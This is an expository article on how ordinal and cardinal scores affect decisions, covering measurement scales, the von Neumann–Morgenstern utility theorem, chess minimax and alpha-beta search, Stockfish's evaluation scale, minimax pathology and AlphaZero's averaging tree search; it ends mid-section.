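# Ordinal and cardinal evaluation in minimax search and reward modelling

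## What a score can mean: order, distance and choice under risk

Many computer programs decide by scoring each option and taking the one with the highest score. A chess program scores the positions it could reach. A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, and engineers usually train it on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. These scores can carry different amounts of information. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning, so scores of 7 and 5 carry the same information as scores of 70 and 5. A cardinal scale also gives meaning to the gaps, so going from 5 to 7 is twice the improvement of going from 4 to 5.

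A program that picks the top-scoring option uses only the order of the scores, but one that averages scores, over dice rolls or over many users, also uses the size of the gaps between them. This is a problem for reward models in particular, because a person who picks the better of two answers reports only an order, while the people who build and use the model often average its scores. Scores that come from comparisons can support a decision with uncertain outcomes only if the comparisons supply the information that decision requires.

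### Scales and relabellings

The usual way to distinguish scales comes from a dispute over whether anyone can measure sensations such as loudness. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years and came little closer to agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed to settle such disputes by asking how far one can change a scale's numbers and still use them for the same purpose. His classic example of an ordinal scale is the hardness scale for minerals. Any strictly increasing transformation, meaning one that preserves the order of the numbers, leaves such a scale as good as it was.

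With temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, one can only move the zero and change the size of the degree. In symbols, x becomes ax + b with a greater than zero, which is called a positive affine transformation. Stevens called scales of this type interval scales, and "cardinal" means the same thing here. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) show in *Basic Measurement Theory* that these changes preserve ratios of temperature differences but not ratios of temperatures. "Today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" has no clear meaning until somebody names the scale, since 20 degrees is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. *Basic Measurement Theory* lists cardinal utility, the economist's measure of how good an outcome is for someone, among the interval scales.

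Stevens applied the same idea to statistics. Every order-preserving relabelling of a list keeps the same item at the median, but only the affine ones always keep the same item at the mean. Extended to choices, his idea implies that a decision procedure needs a cardinal scale if some strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes its choice.

A traveller can take a bus, which will certainly arrive an hour late, or a train, which arrives on time with probability one half and otherwise breaks down and strands everyone overnight. A program scores arriving on time as 10, arriving an hour late as 6 and being stranded as 0, then picks the option with the higher average score.

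| Scores | On time | An hour late (the bus) | Stranded | Train's average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | bus |
| 2x + 3 | 23 | 15 | 3 | 13 | bus |
| x² | 100 | 36 | 0 | 50 | train |

All three rows rank the outcomes in the same order, but with the scores in the last row, going to the station has the highest average. So averaging needs a cardinal scale. Order is enough for choosing the best of several certain outcomes, or for judging each option by its worst possible outcome, which is roughly why minimax search in chess needs only an ordinal scale.

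Some comparisons of averages depend only on the order of the outcomes. If a second train had a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time and the same breakdown otherwise, it would have a higher average than the first under any scoring that respects the order. The sizes of the gaps between scores don't affect which option comes out ahead when one is at least as likely as the other to reach each level of outcome or better. They matter when one option has a higher chance of both the best outcome and the worst.

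Stevens tolerated breaches of his own rule. He noted that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, often with fruitful results, and that the error grows as the true steps on the scale become more unequal. But someone who has only the order cannot know how unequal the steps are.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices between gambles can determine the right gaps between scores. Their theorem treats each gamble as a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a stated probability for each. It makes four assumptions about how the agent ranks lotteries.

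- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. This excludes an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however tiny, is ever worth taking.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, then it also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero. The part that the two mixtures share makes no difference.

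If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. This number is usually called von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, but "risk utility" is shorter and describes its purpose. The theorem requires only that the agent choose as if it used these numbers, whether or not it calculates them or has them in mind.

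The second half of the theorem, that the numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation, matters more here. It means that the agent's preferences between lotteries determine everything about the numbers except their zero and unit.

Set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, and call the resulting utility u. An outcome with u = p is then exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, because both average p. Now relabel every number with some strictly increasing function f and suppose that averages of the new numbers still reproduce every preference. They must reproduce this tie as well, so

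f(p) = p · f(1) + (1 − p) · f(0) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] · p.

The right-hand side is a straight line in p with a positive slope, so f is affine, at least on the values that the outcomes take.

The argument depends on the word "every". It uses one particular tie for each outcome, and if an agent never meets a lottery near that tie, its choices would not reveal a distorted scale. For example, squaring the traveller's scores changes nothing if the only train on offer is 90 per cent reliable, because taking that train ranks higher under both sets of scores. The distortion can therefore go undetected until somebody uses the scale on a closer gamble.

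### The standard gamble

The tie in that argument also provides a way to measure risk utility, which decision analysts call the standard gamble. The analyst assigns the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0, then offers the agent a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The analyst adjusts the probability of the best outcome until the agent is indifferent between the two options. That probability is the middle outcome's risk utility.

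Suppose the traveller is indifferent between the bus and a train that is 60 per cent reliable. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, arriving an hour late then has a utility of 0.6. The scores 10, 6 and 0 fit this, and so do 23, 15 and 3, because in both sets the middle number is six tenths of the way from the lowest to the highest. Squaring 10, 6 and 0 lowers the utility of arriving an hour late to 0.36, and a traveller with that utility would board any train more than 36 per cent reliable. The choice changed from the bus to the train because the train in the table is 50 per cent reliable, which is between 36 and 60.

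The standard proof of the theorem also constructs the utilities by finding these probabilities. Suppose a journey has a 40 per cent chance of arriving on time, a 50 per cent chance of being an hour late and a 10 per cent chance of ending stranded. Under the axioms, the traveller can swap "an hour late" for its equivalent, a 60 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 40 per cent chance of being stranded. The journey then reduces to a gamble between those two outcomes, with a 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 chance of arriving on time. On this scale, the average utility of a lottery is therefore the chance of the best outcome in an equivalent two-outcome gamble, so a lottery with a higher average is better.

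How much freedom an ordering leaves in assigning scores depends on the number of outcomes. With two outcomes, such as success and failure, it leaves none, because an affine transformation turns any two numbers in the right order into any other such pair. If success scores 1 and failure 0, a lottery's average score is its probability of success, so this probability is already a risk utility and nobody needs to run a standard gamble. With three outcomes, if the worst scores 0 and the best 1, the middle outcome's score is free to lie anywhere between them. With n distinct outcomes, n − 2 scores are free.

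In the two-outcome case, the probability of success is a risk utility, but an increasing function of that probability may not be. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability 0.5, while another leads by a coin toss to a situation with a success probability of either 0.1 or 0.8. The second plan is worse, because it succeeds only 45 per cent of the time. But if we score situations by the square of their success probability, the first plan gets 0.25 and the second averages 0.325. Comparing the squares directly ranks any two situations correctly, but averaging them can put the worse plan first, as it does here.

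The standard gamble is unreliable with real people. It assumes that they take stated probabilities at face value, but there is a lot of evidence that people overweight small probabilities and underweight middling and large ones. If someone is indifferent between $10 for sure and a 60 per cent chance of $20, the utility of $10 may be 0.6, or the person's utility may be linear in money and they may be treating 60 per cent as if it were about 50. One answer is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Experimenters have also found that people make choices that violate the independence axiom, as in the Allais paradox, and no set of risk utilities can fit all the choices of someone who does this.

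### Three things called cardinal

Risk utility is one of three quantities that go by the name of cardinal utility, and people mix them up all the time.

Strength of preference is how much better someone considers one outcome than another. It is measured without gambles, by asking the person directly whether going from stranded to an hour late is a bigger improvement than going from an hour late to on time. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate the formal structure with a listener who judges whether one difference in pitch is at least as large as another. These judgments order the differences between pairs of items, whereas ordinary preferences order single items. If there are enough items and the judgments are consistent, they yield an interval scale.

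Researchers also infer scales from choice frequency, the share of times that people pick one option over another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, the logarithm of the odds of preferring A to B equals A's score minus B's. Suppes and Zinnes class such systems as derived measurement, and systems of judged differences as fundamental measurement.

The three measures can disagree about the same outcomes. The traveller might say that the two steps up from stranded are equally large, which puts an hour late at 0.5 for strength of preference, and still refuse to give up the bus unless the train has at least a 60 per cent chance of success. Choice frequencies can differ even more from strength of preference. Nearly everyone offered 11 euros or 10 takes the 11, so the frequency is close to 100 per cent and the inferred gap is huge, although nobody thinks the extra euro matters much. If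 the same people are offered a holiday in the mountains or by the sea, they may split evenly, which makes the inferred gap close to zero even though each person cares a good deal. This happens because a choice frequency partly reflects how much people agree and how reliably they notice a difference.

### Does risk utility measure how much better an outcome is?

Economists saw the problem early. The title of Daniel Ellsberg's 1954 article, "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'", already separates the older idea from the new one. William Baumol was blunter in "The Cardinal Which is Ordinal" (1958). In a passage quoted on Econlib, he wrote that the von Neumann–Morgenstern index is "just an ordinal measure" in the sense that neoclassical economists gave the words. This is compatible with the theorem, although it sounds like a contradiction. The index is cardinal in that averaging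 requires the gaps between its values, but it encodes only a ranking of lotteries.

The dispute sharpened because John Harsanyi had built an ethical argument on risk utility in the 1950s. His Aggregation Theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that a social observer's do too, and that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. The observer's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If the observer also shares any preference that someone holds and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive. Harsanyi took this to be a proof of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best state of affairs is the one with the greatest sum of well-being.

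In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) distinguish two objections that followed. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's sum may add up the wrong things. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, and nothing in the theorem connects well-being to numbers that serve only to predict choices between lotteries. John Weymark objected that the sum itself is an artefact of how the preferences are represented. The axioms describe a preference ordering, which any increasing function of expected utility can represent, just as one may rank plans by the square of their success probability. If the preferences of the observer and the individuals are represented in this way, they no longer take the form of a plain sum.

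One way to answer both is to assume an axiom linking gambles to strength of preference. For the traveller, a coin toss between on time and stranded would be at least as good as a certain hour's delay exactly when the step from an hour late to on time is at least as large as the step from stranded to an hour late. If the general version of this axiom holds, risk utility does measure strength of preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin reject this route as question-begging, and they seem right, since the dispute is about travellers who call the two steps equal and still refuse the coin toss.

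Their own argument is less direct. They start with a utilitarian observer who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and suppose that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of people's risk utilities must then give the same ranking. If people's levels of well-being can vary independently enough, the two sums can agree only when each person's risk utility is an affine transformation of that person's well-being. The result is interesting because nobody assumed this relation at the start. But people who doubt that a social observer should follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will reject the supposition about lotteries. The argument also needs at least two people. With only one, the equation that makes the relation affine no longer constrains anything, so the result cannot help with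 a single agent whose attitude to risk does not match their strength of preference.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Greaves offers another defence of Harsanyi. She asks whether a cube that is "twice as big" as another has twice the edge length, face area or volume. Ordinary usage determines which of two cubes is bigger, but not which of these measures "twice as big" refers to. She suspects that "well-being" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing two quantities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had compared utility to temperature, which began as an ordering and acquired meaningful intervals as thermometry developed.

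Greaves also found three rival ways to set the size of the gaps: counting the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, borrowing the units of whatever in the brain underlies happiness, and using how separate parts of a good life add up. She finds each either doubtful or dependent on facts that nobody has yet. That is a decent reply to Sen's charge that Harsanyi missed an independent quantity, though a supporter of direct strength judgments will say that the difficulty of fixing a unit does not make those judgments meaningless. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that one defence, by John Broome and Mathias Risse, rightly identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he found the defence inadequate on normative grounds.

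Most of this debate is about whether sums of risk utility should be called sums of well-being. A program choosing between lotteries can leave that question open, because everyone in the debate accepts that risk utility represents the choices between lotteries of an agent who satisfies the axioms. Such a program instead faces the question of whether judged strength of preference, or a scale built on choice frequencies, can substitute for risk utility when nobody has asked about gambles. That substitution requires a linking assumption like the one about the coin toss, which may hold only for some people and some outcomes.

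Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2006), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, derived people's utility for money from both choices under risk and direct judgments of strength of preference. The risky choices gave the familiar inconsistencies when analysed with plain expected utility. When analysed with prospect theory, which allows for the way people distort probabilities, they gave one consistent cardinal index, and the paper bases its case for reconciling the two kinds of utility on this result. Some of the apparent conflict may therefore come from how people handle probabilities and not from how they value outcomes. This is encouraging for sums of money, but the result required a correction for distorted probabilities, which cannot be estimated from data that contain no gambles.

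## A chess engine: minimax needs only the order of positions

Chess has no chance or hidden information, and the players take turns, so a program can represent the possible continuations of a game as a tree. Each node is a position and each branch is a legal move. The program would know exactly what each move leads to if it could follow every branch to the end of the game, but there are far too many continuations. It therefore stops after some number of moves and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function. By convention, high scores are good for White and low scores for Black.

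Minimax is a rule for carrying these scores back up the tree. Each position gets the highest score among the positions one move later if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is to move. Émile Borel probably had the idea first, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Minimax* page, though people usually credit John von Neumann, who published it in 1928. Von Neumann worked back from finished games. Norbert Wiener later suggested working back from estimates of positions a few moves ahead, as chess programs do.

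### A small tree

Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program stops searching there and scores the nine resulting positions in pawns.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 6 | 1 |
| B | −2, 9, 5 | −2 |
| C | 4, 2, 0 | 0 |

Black will pick the lowest score in whichever row White chooses, so White should play A. Move B can lead to the best position in the tree, but Black won't choose the reply that reaches it.

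The program can work this out without reading all nine scores. The first row guarantees White at least 1. The first reply to B scores −2, so Black can hold B to −2 or less, and the program can skip the 9 and the 5. It has to read all of C's row, because only the last score, 0, is below 1. If the 0 had come first, the program could have skipped two more positions.

This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. In deeper trees the program keeps two bounds, alpha, the minimum score White can already guarantee, and beta, the maximum score Black can already hold White to. It stops searching a position as soon as the position's score can't fall between them. This gives the same result as full minimax but can require scoring far fewer positions. Four plies (a ply is one move by one player) with 36 legal moves each give about 1.7 million final positions. If the program always tries the best move first,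 alpha-beta has to score only about 2,600 of them.

### Why the distances drop out

Applying any strictly increasing function f to the score of every final position changes the minimax score of every position in the tree from v to f(v).

This holds for the final positions by construction. Now take a position where White is to move, and suppose the claim holds for all the positions it leads to, with old scores v₁, …, vₖ. If vⱼ is the largest of these, then f(vⱼ) is the largest of the new scores, because f preserves order. So

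max(f(v₁), …, f(vₖ)) = f(vⱼ) = f(max(v₁, …, vₖ)).

The same argument works for the minimum when Black is to move. The claim then holds for every position by induction from the bottom of the tree upwards.

Because f is strictly increasing, two moves have equal new scores only if they had equal old ones. The set of best moves is therefore the same. Alpha-beta also prunes the same branches, since it only checks whether one score is at least as high as another, and f doesn't change the result.

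Here is the small tree with two other sets of scores. In the second row, each position's score is its rank, counting from the worst.

| Scores | After A | After B | After C | Lowest for A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 3, 6 | −2, 9, 5 | 4, 2, 0 | 1, −2, 0 | A |
| place in the order | 3, 5, 8 | 1, 9, 7 | 6, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | A |
| 2ˣ | 2, 8, 64 | 0.25, 512, 32 | 16, 4, 1 | 2, 0.25, 1 | A |

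White plays A every time, and alpha-beta skips the same two positions, even though the best position after B is 9 pawns up in the first row and worth 512 in the last.

In the lecture slides *Expecti-Max Search for Stochastic Games*, Weld (2016) calls this "insensitivity to monotonic transformations". It holds because a maximum or minimum is always one of the numbers being compared, so the score at the top of the tree is the score of some position at the bottom. An average is usually a new number, and its place in the order depends on the distances between the scores. The result therefore fails for games with dice, and for games where the players move simultaneously and have to randomise.

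### Ties and signs

Rounding and clipping are not strictly increasing, because they can give different positions the same score. Suppose the program recorded only whether White is at least two pawns ahead, at least two behind, or in between. Moves A and C would then both count as "in between", and the program might play C. It would still compute the correctly rounded minimax score, but it could not use the rounded scores to choose between the two moves.

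Most engines use a version of minimax called negamax, which scores each position from the point of view of the player to move. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the program can flip the sign at each ply and always take the maximum, instead of alternating between maximum and minimum. A rescoring f then also has to treat the two players alike, which means f(−x) = −f(x). Cubing the scores satisfies this condition, but adding a nonzero constant does not.

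For example, suppose White can choose between a line that stops after one ply with White 2 pawns up and a line that stops after two plies with White 1 pawn up. The first line ends with Black to move, so its raw score is −2, which becomes 2 after one sign flip. The second ends with White to move, so its raw score is 1, which is still 1 after two sign flips. White correctly chooses the first line. Now add 3 to every raw score. The first line's raw score becomes 1, which flips to −1, while the second's becomes 4 and is still 4 after two flips, so White chooses the wrong line. If every line stopped at the same depth, the added constant would not change White's choice, but real engines search some lines much deeper than others.

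### What the scores of a real engine mean

Stockfish is a free chess engine, far stronger than any human player. It used to report scores in pawns, but it now evaluates positions with a neural network whose output has little to do with counting pieces. The developers therefore tied the reported score to game results. According to the Stockfish documentation, a score of 1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances for both sides with a draw almost certain. The developers calibrate these scores using a *WDL model* (for win, draw and loss) based on games that the engine plays against itself.

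The 2025 source code of Stockfish contains a rough version of the conversion. If v is the engine's internal score,

chance of a win = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v)/b)), chance of a loss = 1 / (1 + exp((a + v)/b)).

Here a is 356, so 356 internal points correspond to a reported score of about 1.0. The number b depends on how many pieces are left. With roughly three quarters of the material on the board, b is 134, and the formulas give the following results. The last column counts a draw as half a point.

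| Internal score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 87% | 7% | 0.50 |
| 356 | 50% | 50% | under 1% | 0.75 |
| 712 | 93% | 7% | under 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 1,068 | 99.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 0.998 |

The steps in the first column are equal, but the first step is worth about 0.25 points and the last about 0.03. Plain minimax chooses the same move with either column, as long as the material is the same. Averaging over positions would require choosing one of the columns.

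Positions often differ in material, though, and then converting scores to winning chances can change their order. With all the pieces on the board, 712 internal points mean an 87 per cent chance of winning. With about a quarter of the material left, 605 points mean more than 92 per cent. Minimax on scores can therefore choose a different move from minimax on winning chances. The proof doesn't cover such changes in order.

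The chances also depend on who is playing. According to the documentation, even a negative score can turn into a win against a weak opponent. The chess site Lichess has a much flatter curve, quoted in a forum thread titled *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, which converts a score of 1.0 into 59 per cent. That curve gives 50 per cent for a level position, so it should be compared with Stockfish's 0.75 expected points rather than its 50 per cent chance of a win. Both curves rise with the score, so at fixed material they rank positions in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them.

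Stockfish can consult tablebases, which are databases of solved endgames. It reports 200.00 on entering a position that a tablebase lists as won, and subtracts 0.01 for each ply needed to get there, so 199.50 means a forced route of 50 plies. The gap between 199.50 and 200.00 is therefore a number of plies, while the gap between 0.50 and 1.00 is a change in winning chances. Averaging scores across this combined scale would be badly misleading, but the scale works for minimax because it correctly ranks a proven win above an unproven one and a quick win above a slow one.

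### Where the engine uses distances

Stockfish adds other techniques to minimax, and many of them do use the distances between scores. According to the documentation, plain minimax, which searches every line, would reach a depth of only 8 or perhaps 10 plies. Alpha-beta reaches further, and to go deeper still, Stockfish drops or shortens lines that look unpromising, without proof that they are bad. By the documentation's estimate, Stockfish 15.1 at depth 50 considers about 1.5 moves per ply, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. It can therefore miss a short checkmate that plain minimax would find at a much lower depth.

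Futility pruning is one way to drop lines. Suppose White already has a line worth 1 pawn, and the program reaches a position near its depth limit that scores −3. A quiet move (one that doesn't capture anything or give check) rarely gains four pawns, so the program skips the quiet moves. To decide this, it adds a safety margin to the position's score and compares the total with the score White is already sure of. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Futility Pruning* page, the margin is usually at most the value of a minor piece (a bishop or knight, about three pawns) one ply from the end, and closer to a rook (about five) two plies from the end. Stockfish's basic margin is 110 internal points per remaining ply, or about 0.3 on the reported scale, and the engine reduces it when the position has been improving.

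Futility pruning with a fixed margin needs a cardinal scale, because the margin is a difference between scores and rescoring can change which move the program chooses. Suppose the margin is 3, White is sure of a score of 1, and the position in question scores −1 but has a quiet move that would bring it to 2. Since −1 + 3 is more than 1, the program searches the position and finds the move. If every score is doubled but the margin stays at 3, the position scores −2 and White is sure of 2. Since −2 + 3 is less than 2, the program skips the position and misses the better line. Doubling the margin as well fixes this. But if the scores were cubed, no single margin would work, because the gap from 0 to 1 would stay at 1 while the gap from 5 to 6 would grow to 91.

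Aspiration windows also use distances between scores, but a poor choice of distance does less harm here. The program guesses the score from earlier estimates, then sets alpha just below the guess and beta just above it. These narrow bounds let it prune more than it could if it started with no bounds. If the score falls inside the window, it is the true minimax score. Otherwise the program widens the window and searches again. With pure alpha-beta, a badly chosen window slows the search but never changes the answer.

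In Stockfish, the window can also affect the move chosen, because the engine reduces the search depth by one ply each time the score comes out above the window. Under a clock, the time lost to repeated searches can change the move too. Stockfish also uses distances between scores to decide how long to think. It allots more time when its score has dropped since earlier searches, and how much more depends on the size of the drop.

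The engine also deliberately breaks some ties between draws. To avoid missing draws by repetition, it scores a draw as −1 or +1 internal points instead of 0, depending on a running count of the positions searched. And it clips the scores of ordinary positions so that none can reach the range reserved for tablebase wins. Clipping could in principle give two good positions the same score, but it keeps estimates separate from proven wins, which is the more important distinction.

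### When the scores are only estimates

The invariance proof shows that minimax ignores the distances between scores, not that ignoring them is wise. If the program could search every line to the end of the game, minimax would be the right rule against a perfect opponent. But an evaluation function makes mistakes, and minimax treats its scores as though they were true. Kaindl, Horacek and Scheucher (2017) recount in *Product Propagation* that the computer scientist Judea Pearl compared this to a deadly sin of statistics, computing a function of the estimates instead of estimating the function.

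Suppose each score is the probability that White has a forced win. In one position Black has three replies, and each leaves White with a forced win with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Minimax scores this position 0.6. But White has a forced win there only if all three replies leave White with one, and the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. White would do much better to head for a position where Black has a single reply and White's chance is 0.5, but minimax chooses the first position because 0.6 is greater than 0.5.

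The alternative is called the product rule. Where Black is to move, multiply White's winning probabilities. Where White is to move, one winning move is enough, so the probability is one minus the chance that every move fails:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

The product rule depends on the scale of its scores even more than averaging does. It ranks a position with three replies at 0.6 above a position with a single reply at 0.2, because 0.6³ = 0.216 is greater than 0.2. Replacing each score p with 0.5 + 0.5p, a positive affine transformation that would leave any comparison of averages unchanged, reverses this ranking, because the products become 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.6. The scores therefore have to be actual probabilities, with the correct zero and unit.

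They also have to be independent, and in chess they usually aren't. Positions that differ by one move share most of their features, so if White's attack works, it may well work against all three replies. If White always beats either all three replies or none, White wins with probability 0.6, and minimax is exactly right. Minimax gives the highest value that the three probabilities allow, since White can't beat all the replies more often than it beats any one of them. Suppose the replies have the same outcome with probability c and are independent otherwise. White's chance is then 0.6c + 0.216(1 − c). Minimax's choice in the example is right only if this exceeds 0.5, which requires c to be above about 0.74.

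### Searching deeper and playing worse

If minimax mishandles errors, searching deeper might lead to worse decisions, because the program applies the faulty rule more times. In the early 1980s Dana Nau and Don Beal independently showed that this can happen. The effect, called minimax pathology, occurs in infinitely many games. Nau then demonstrated it in a playable game that Pearl had devised, in which the randomly chosen starting contents of the squares determine the results of the final positions. This conflicted with the experience of chess programmers, whose programs played better when they searched deeper.

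*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) gives simple formulas that help to explain both facts. Suppose a game has two moves in each position, and an evaluation function reports only "won" or "lost" and is wrong with probability e. White is to move, and the search looks one ply ahead.

- If both moves win, the search goes wrong only when the evaluation misjudges both of them, with probability e².
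- If one move wins and the other loses, the search goes wrong when the evaluation misjudges the winning move and gets the losing one right, with probability e(1 − e).
- If both moves lose, one mistake is enough, and the probability is 1 − (1 − e)².

When e is 10 per cent, these come to 1, 9 and 19 per cent. Searching is worse than not searching only when both moves lose. That case arises in every game where either side can win, so Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that any such game has pathological patches.

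Whether the errors grow or shrink overall depends on how similar neighbouring positions are. Suppose a Black move is added above the White move, so that the tree ends in four positions, and e stays at 10 per cent. The search gets the top position wrong 2 per cent of the time if all four are won for White, and 3.6 per cent of the time if all four are lost, so searching helps a lot in both cases. But suppose the four positions differ as much as the true result at the top allows. If the top position is won, each White move then offers one winning and one losing option. If it is lost, only one of the four final positions is won. Either way, the search raises the error from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent.

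Beal, and Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, arrived early on at roughly this explanation, that minimax works in real games because sibling positions have similar values. The early models had no such similarity. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) derives that in a model without it, the error tends to 50 per cent as the search gets deeper, which is no better than tossing a coin. Pearl proposed a different explanation, which he called traps. Real games can end abruptly, and a search that reaches a checkmate scores it without error.

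The two-valued evaluation function was also part of the problem. Anton Scheucher and Hermann Kaindl found in simulations that functions with many distinct values gave sharply fewer errors at greater depth. Such functions are more reliable when one side is far ahead, and a deeper search reaches more of those positions. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, found that the pathology disappears from a model with real-valued scores once the evaluation error is modelled appropriately. These findings fit minimax's need for the order of positions, because a function that returns only "won" or "lost" gives many positions the same score and so loses most of that order.

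In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested the main explanations of pathology against each other. In artificial trees, pathology was more common and more severe when positions had many moves, neighbouring positions were dissimilar and the evaluation function had few distinct values. In the chess endgames they studied, deeper search was generally better, but between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of positions were locally pathological. The African board game kalah was pathological throughout when players had enough moves to choose from.

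Aleksander Sadikov and colleagues studied the endgame of king and rook against king and found that, as the search got deeper, the scores could get less accurate while the decisions got better. Evaluation functions tend to be biased, and a deeper search can carry more of the bias up to the top of the search tree. But the bias was similar for all the positions at the edge of the search, so it mostly preserved their order, which is all that minimax uses.

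### Minimax against the product rule

Pathology comes from mishandled errors, so the product rule was an obvious thing to try. Nau (1983) tested it on a game in which the results of the final positions were independent, and it found the right move more often than minimax did. When he made the results depend on one another, the advantage disappeared.

Kaindl and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, using artificial trees built to resemble chess. For two-ply searches, they examined every case where minimax and the product rule choose different moves and only one of the moves wins. The product rule chose the winning move in 50.8 per cent of these cases, and minimax in 49.2 per cent. If the evaluation function is equally likely to be wrong everywhere, minimax does better than the product rule only once about 95 per cent of evaluations are correct.

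Minimax's choice can depend entirely on one badly misjudged position, while the product rule can let a very good position make up for a slightly bad one. Suppose Black's two replies to one move leave White with estimated chances of 0.48 and 0.95, and the replies to another move leave 0.6 and 0.6. The product rule chooses the first move, by 0.456 to 0.36. If the 0.48 position is indeed lost, the first move loses unless Black blunders. Minimax chooses the second move, because its worst outcome is 0.6 rather than 0.48. Kaindl and colleagues argue that the product rule is the one that relies on the opponent's mistakes, whereas Pearl had thought minimax was the rule suited to fallible opponents.

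They also had the two rules play 393,213 pairs of simulated games, with each rule moving first once per pair. At a depth of two plies, the product rule won both games of a pair 5,212 times and minimax 4,834 times. Minimax did better at three plies and at five or more. In these games the product rule had only estimated probabilities. When it had the true ones, it beat minimax at every depth tested, so the distances contain useful information that minimax doesn't use.

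But no chess program has the true probabilities, and both rules searched to the same depth in these contests. Standard pruning methods let minimax skip some replies, because a minimum depends on only one of them, whereas every reply changes a product. With the good move ordering of real chess programs, pruning can nearly double the depth that minimax reaches with the same effort. In the simulations, minimax at eight plies made clearly fewer errors than the product rule made at four plies with the true probabilities.

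## AlphaZero: the same game with averaged scores

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. In chess it faces the same tree of moves as Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that AlphaZero averages the evaluations of the positions below a move, whereas alpha-beta computes their minimax. Averaging, unlike minimax, uses the distances between scores, so AlphaZero's algorithm needs a cardinal scale even though the game is the same.

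### How the search works

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position to the tree at a time and concentrates on the moves that look best so far. To guide the search, a neural network takes a position and returns two outputs. The first is a probability for each legal move, used as a rough guide to which moves to explore. The second is a value v, which estimates the result of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win). Each simulation has four steps.

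1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that it hasn't added yet.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the new position's value. If the game is over there, the program uses the actual result. Older versions of the method instead played random moves to the end of the game.
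4. Backup: the program adds the value to the running total of every move on the path, with the sign flipped for the opponent's moves, and adds one to each move's visit count.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. In matches it plays the move with the most visits.

During selection, the program picks the move a in position s that has the highest value of the following formula, which *Chess AI* (2021) gives in full:

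Q(s, a) + C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the mean of the values backed up through the move, and P(s, a) is the network's probability for it. N(s, a) is the number of visits to this move, and N(s) is the number of visits to all moves in the position. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with high P(s, a) and few visits. C(s) sets the weight of the bonus and grows very slowly with N(s).

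In this search, the distances between scores affect which move has the higher mean and how large a difference in means is relative to a difference in exploration bonuses.

### The mean of the backed-up values

Suppose White can play A or B, Black has two replies to each, and the program has run one simulation through each reply. Scores range from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Scores | After A | After B | Mean for A, B | Lowest for A, B |
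|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.1 |
| x² | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.64 | 0.25, 0.325 | 0.25, 0.01 |

A has the higher mean in the first row and B in the second, but minimax chooses A in both.

The same thing could happen with a real engine's scores. On Stockfish's internal scale, two positions scored at 356 average 356, while one at 0 and one at 1,068 average 534. With about three quarters of the material on the board, both pairs average about 0.75 expected points, despite the second pair's much higher average score.

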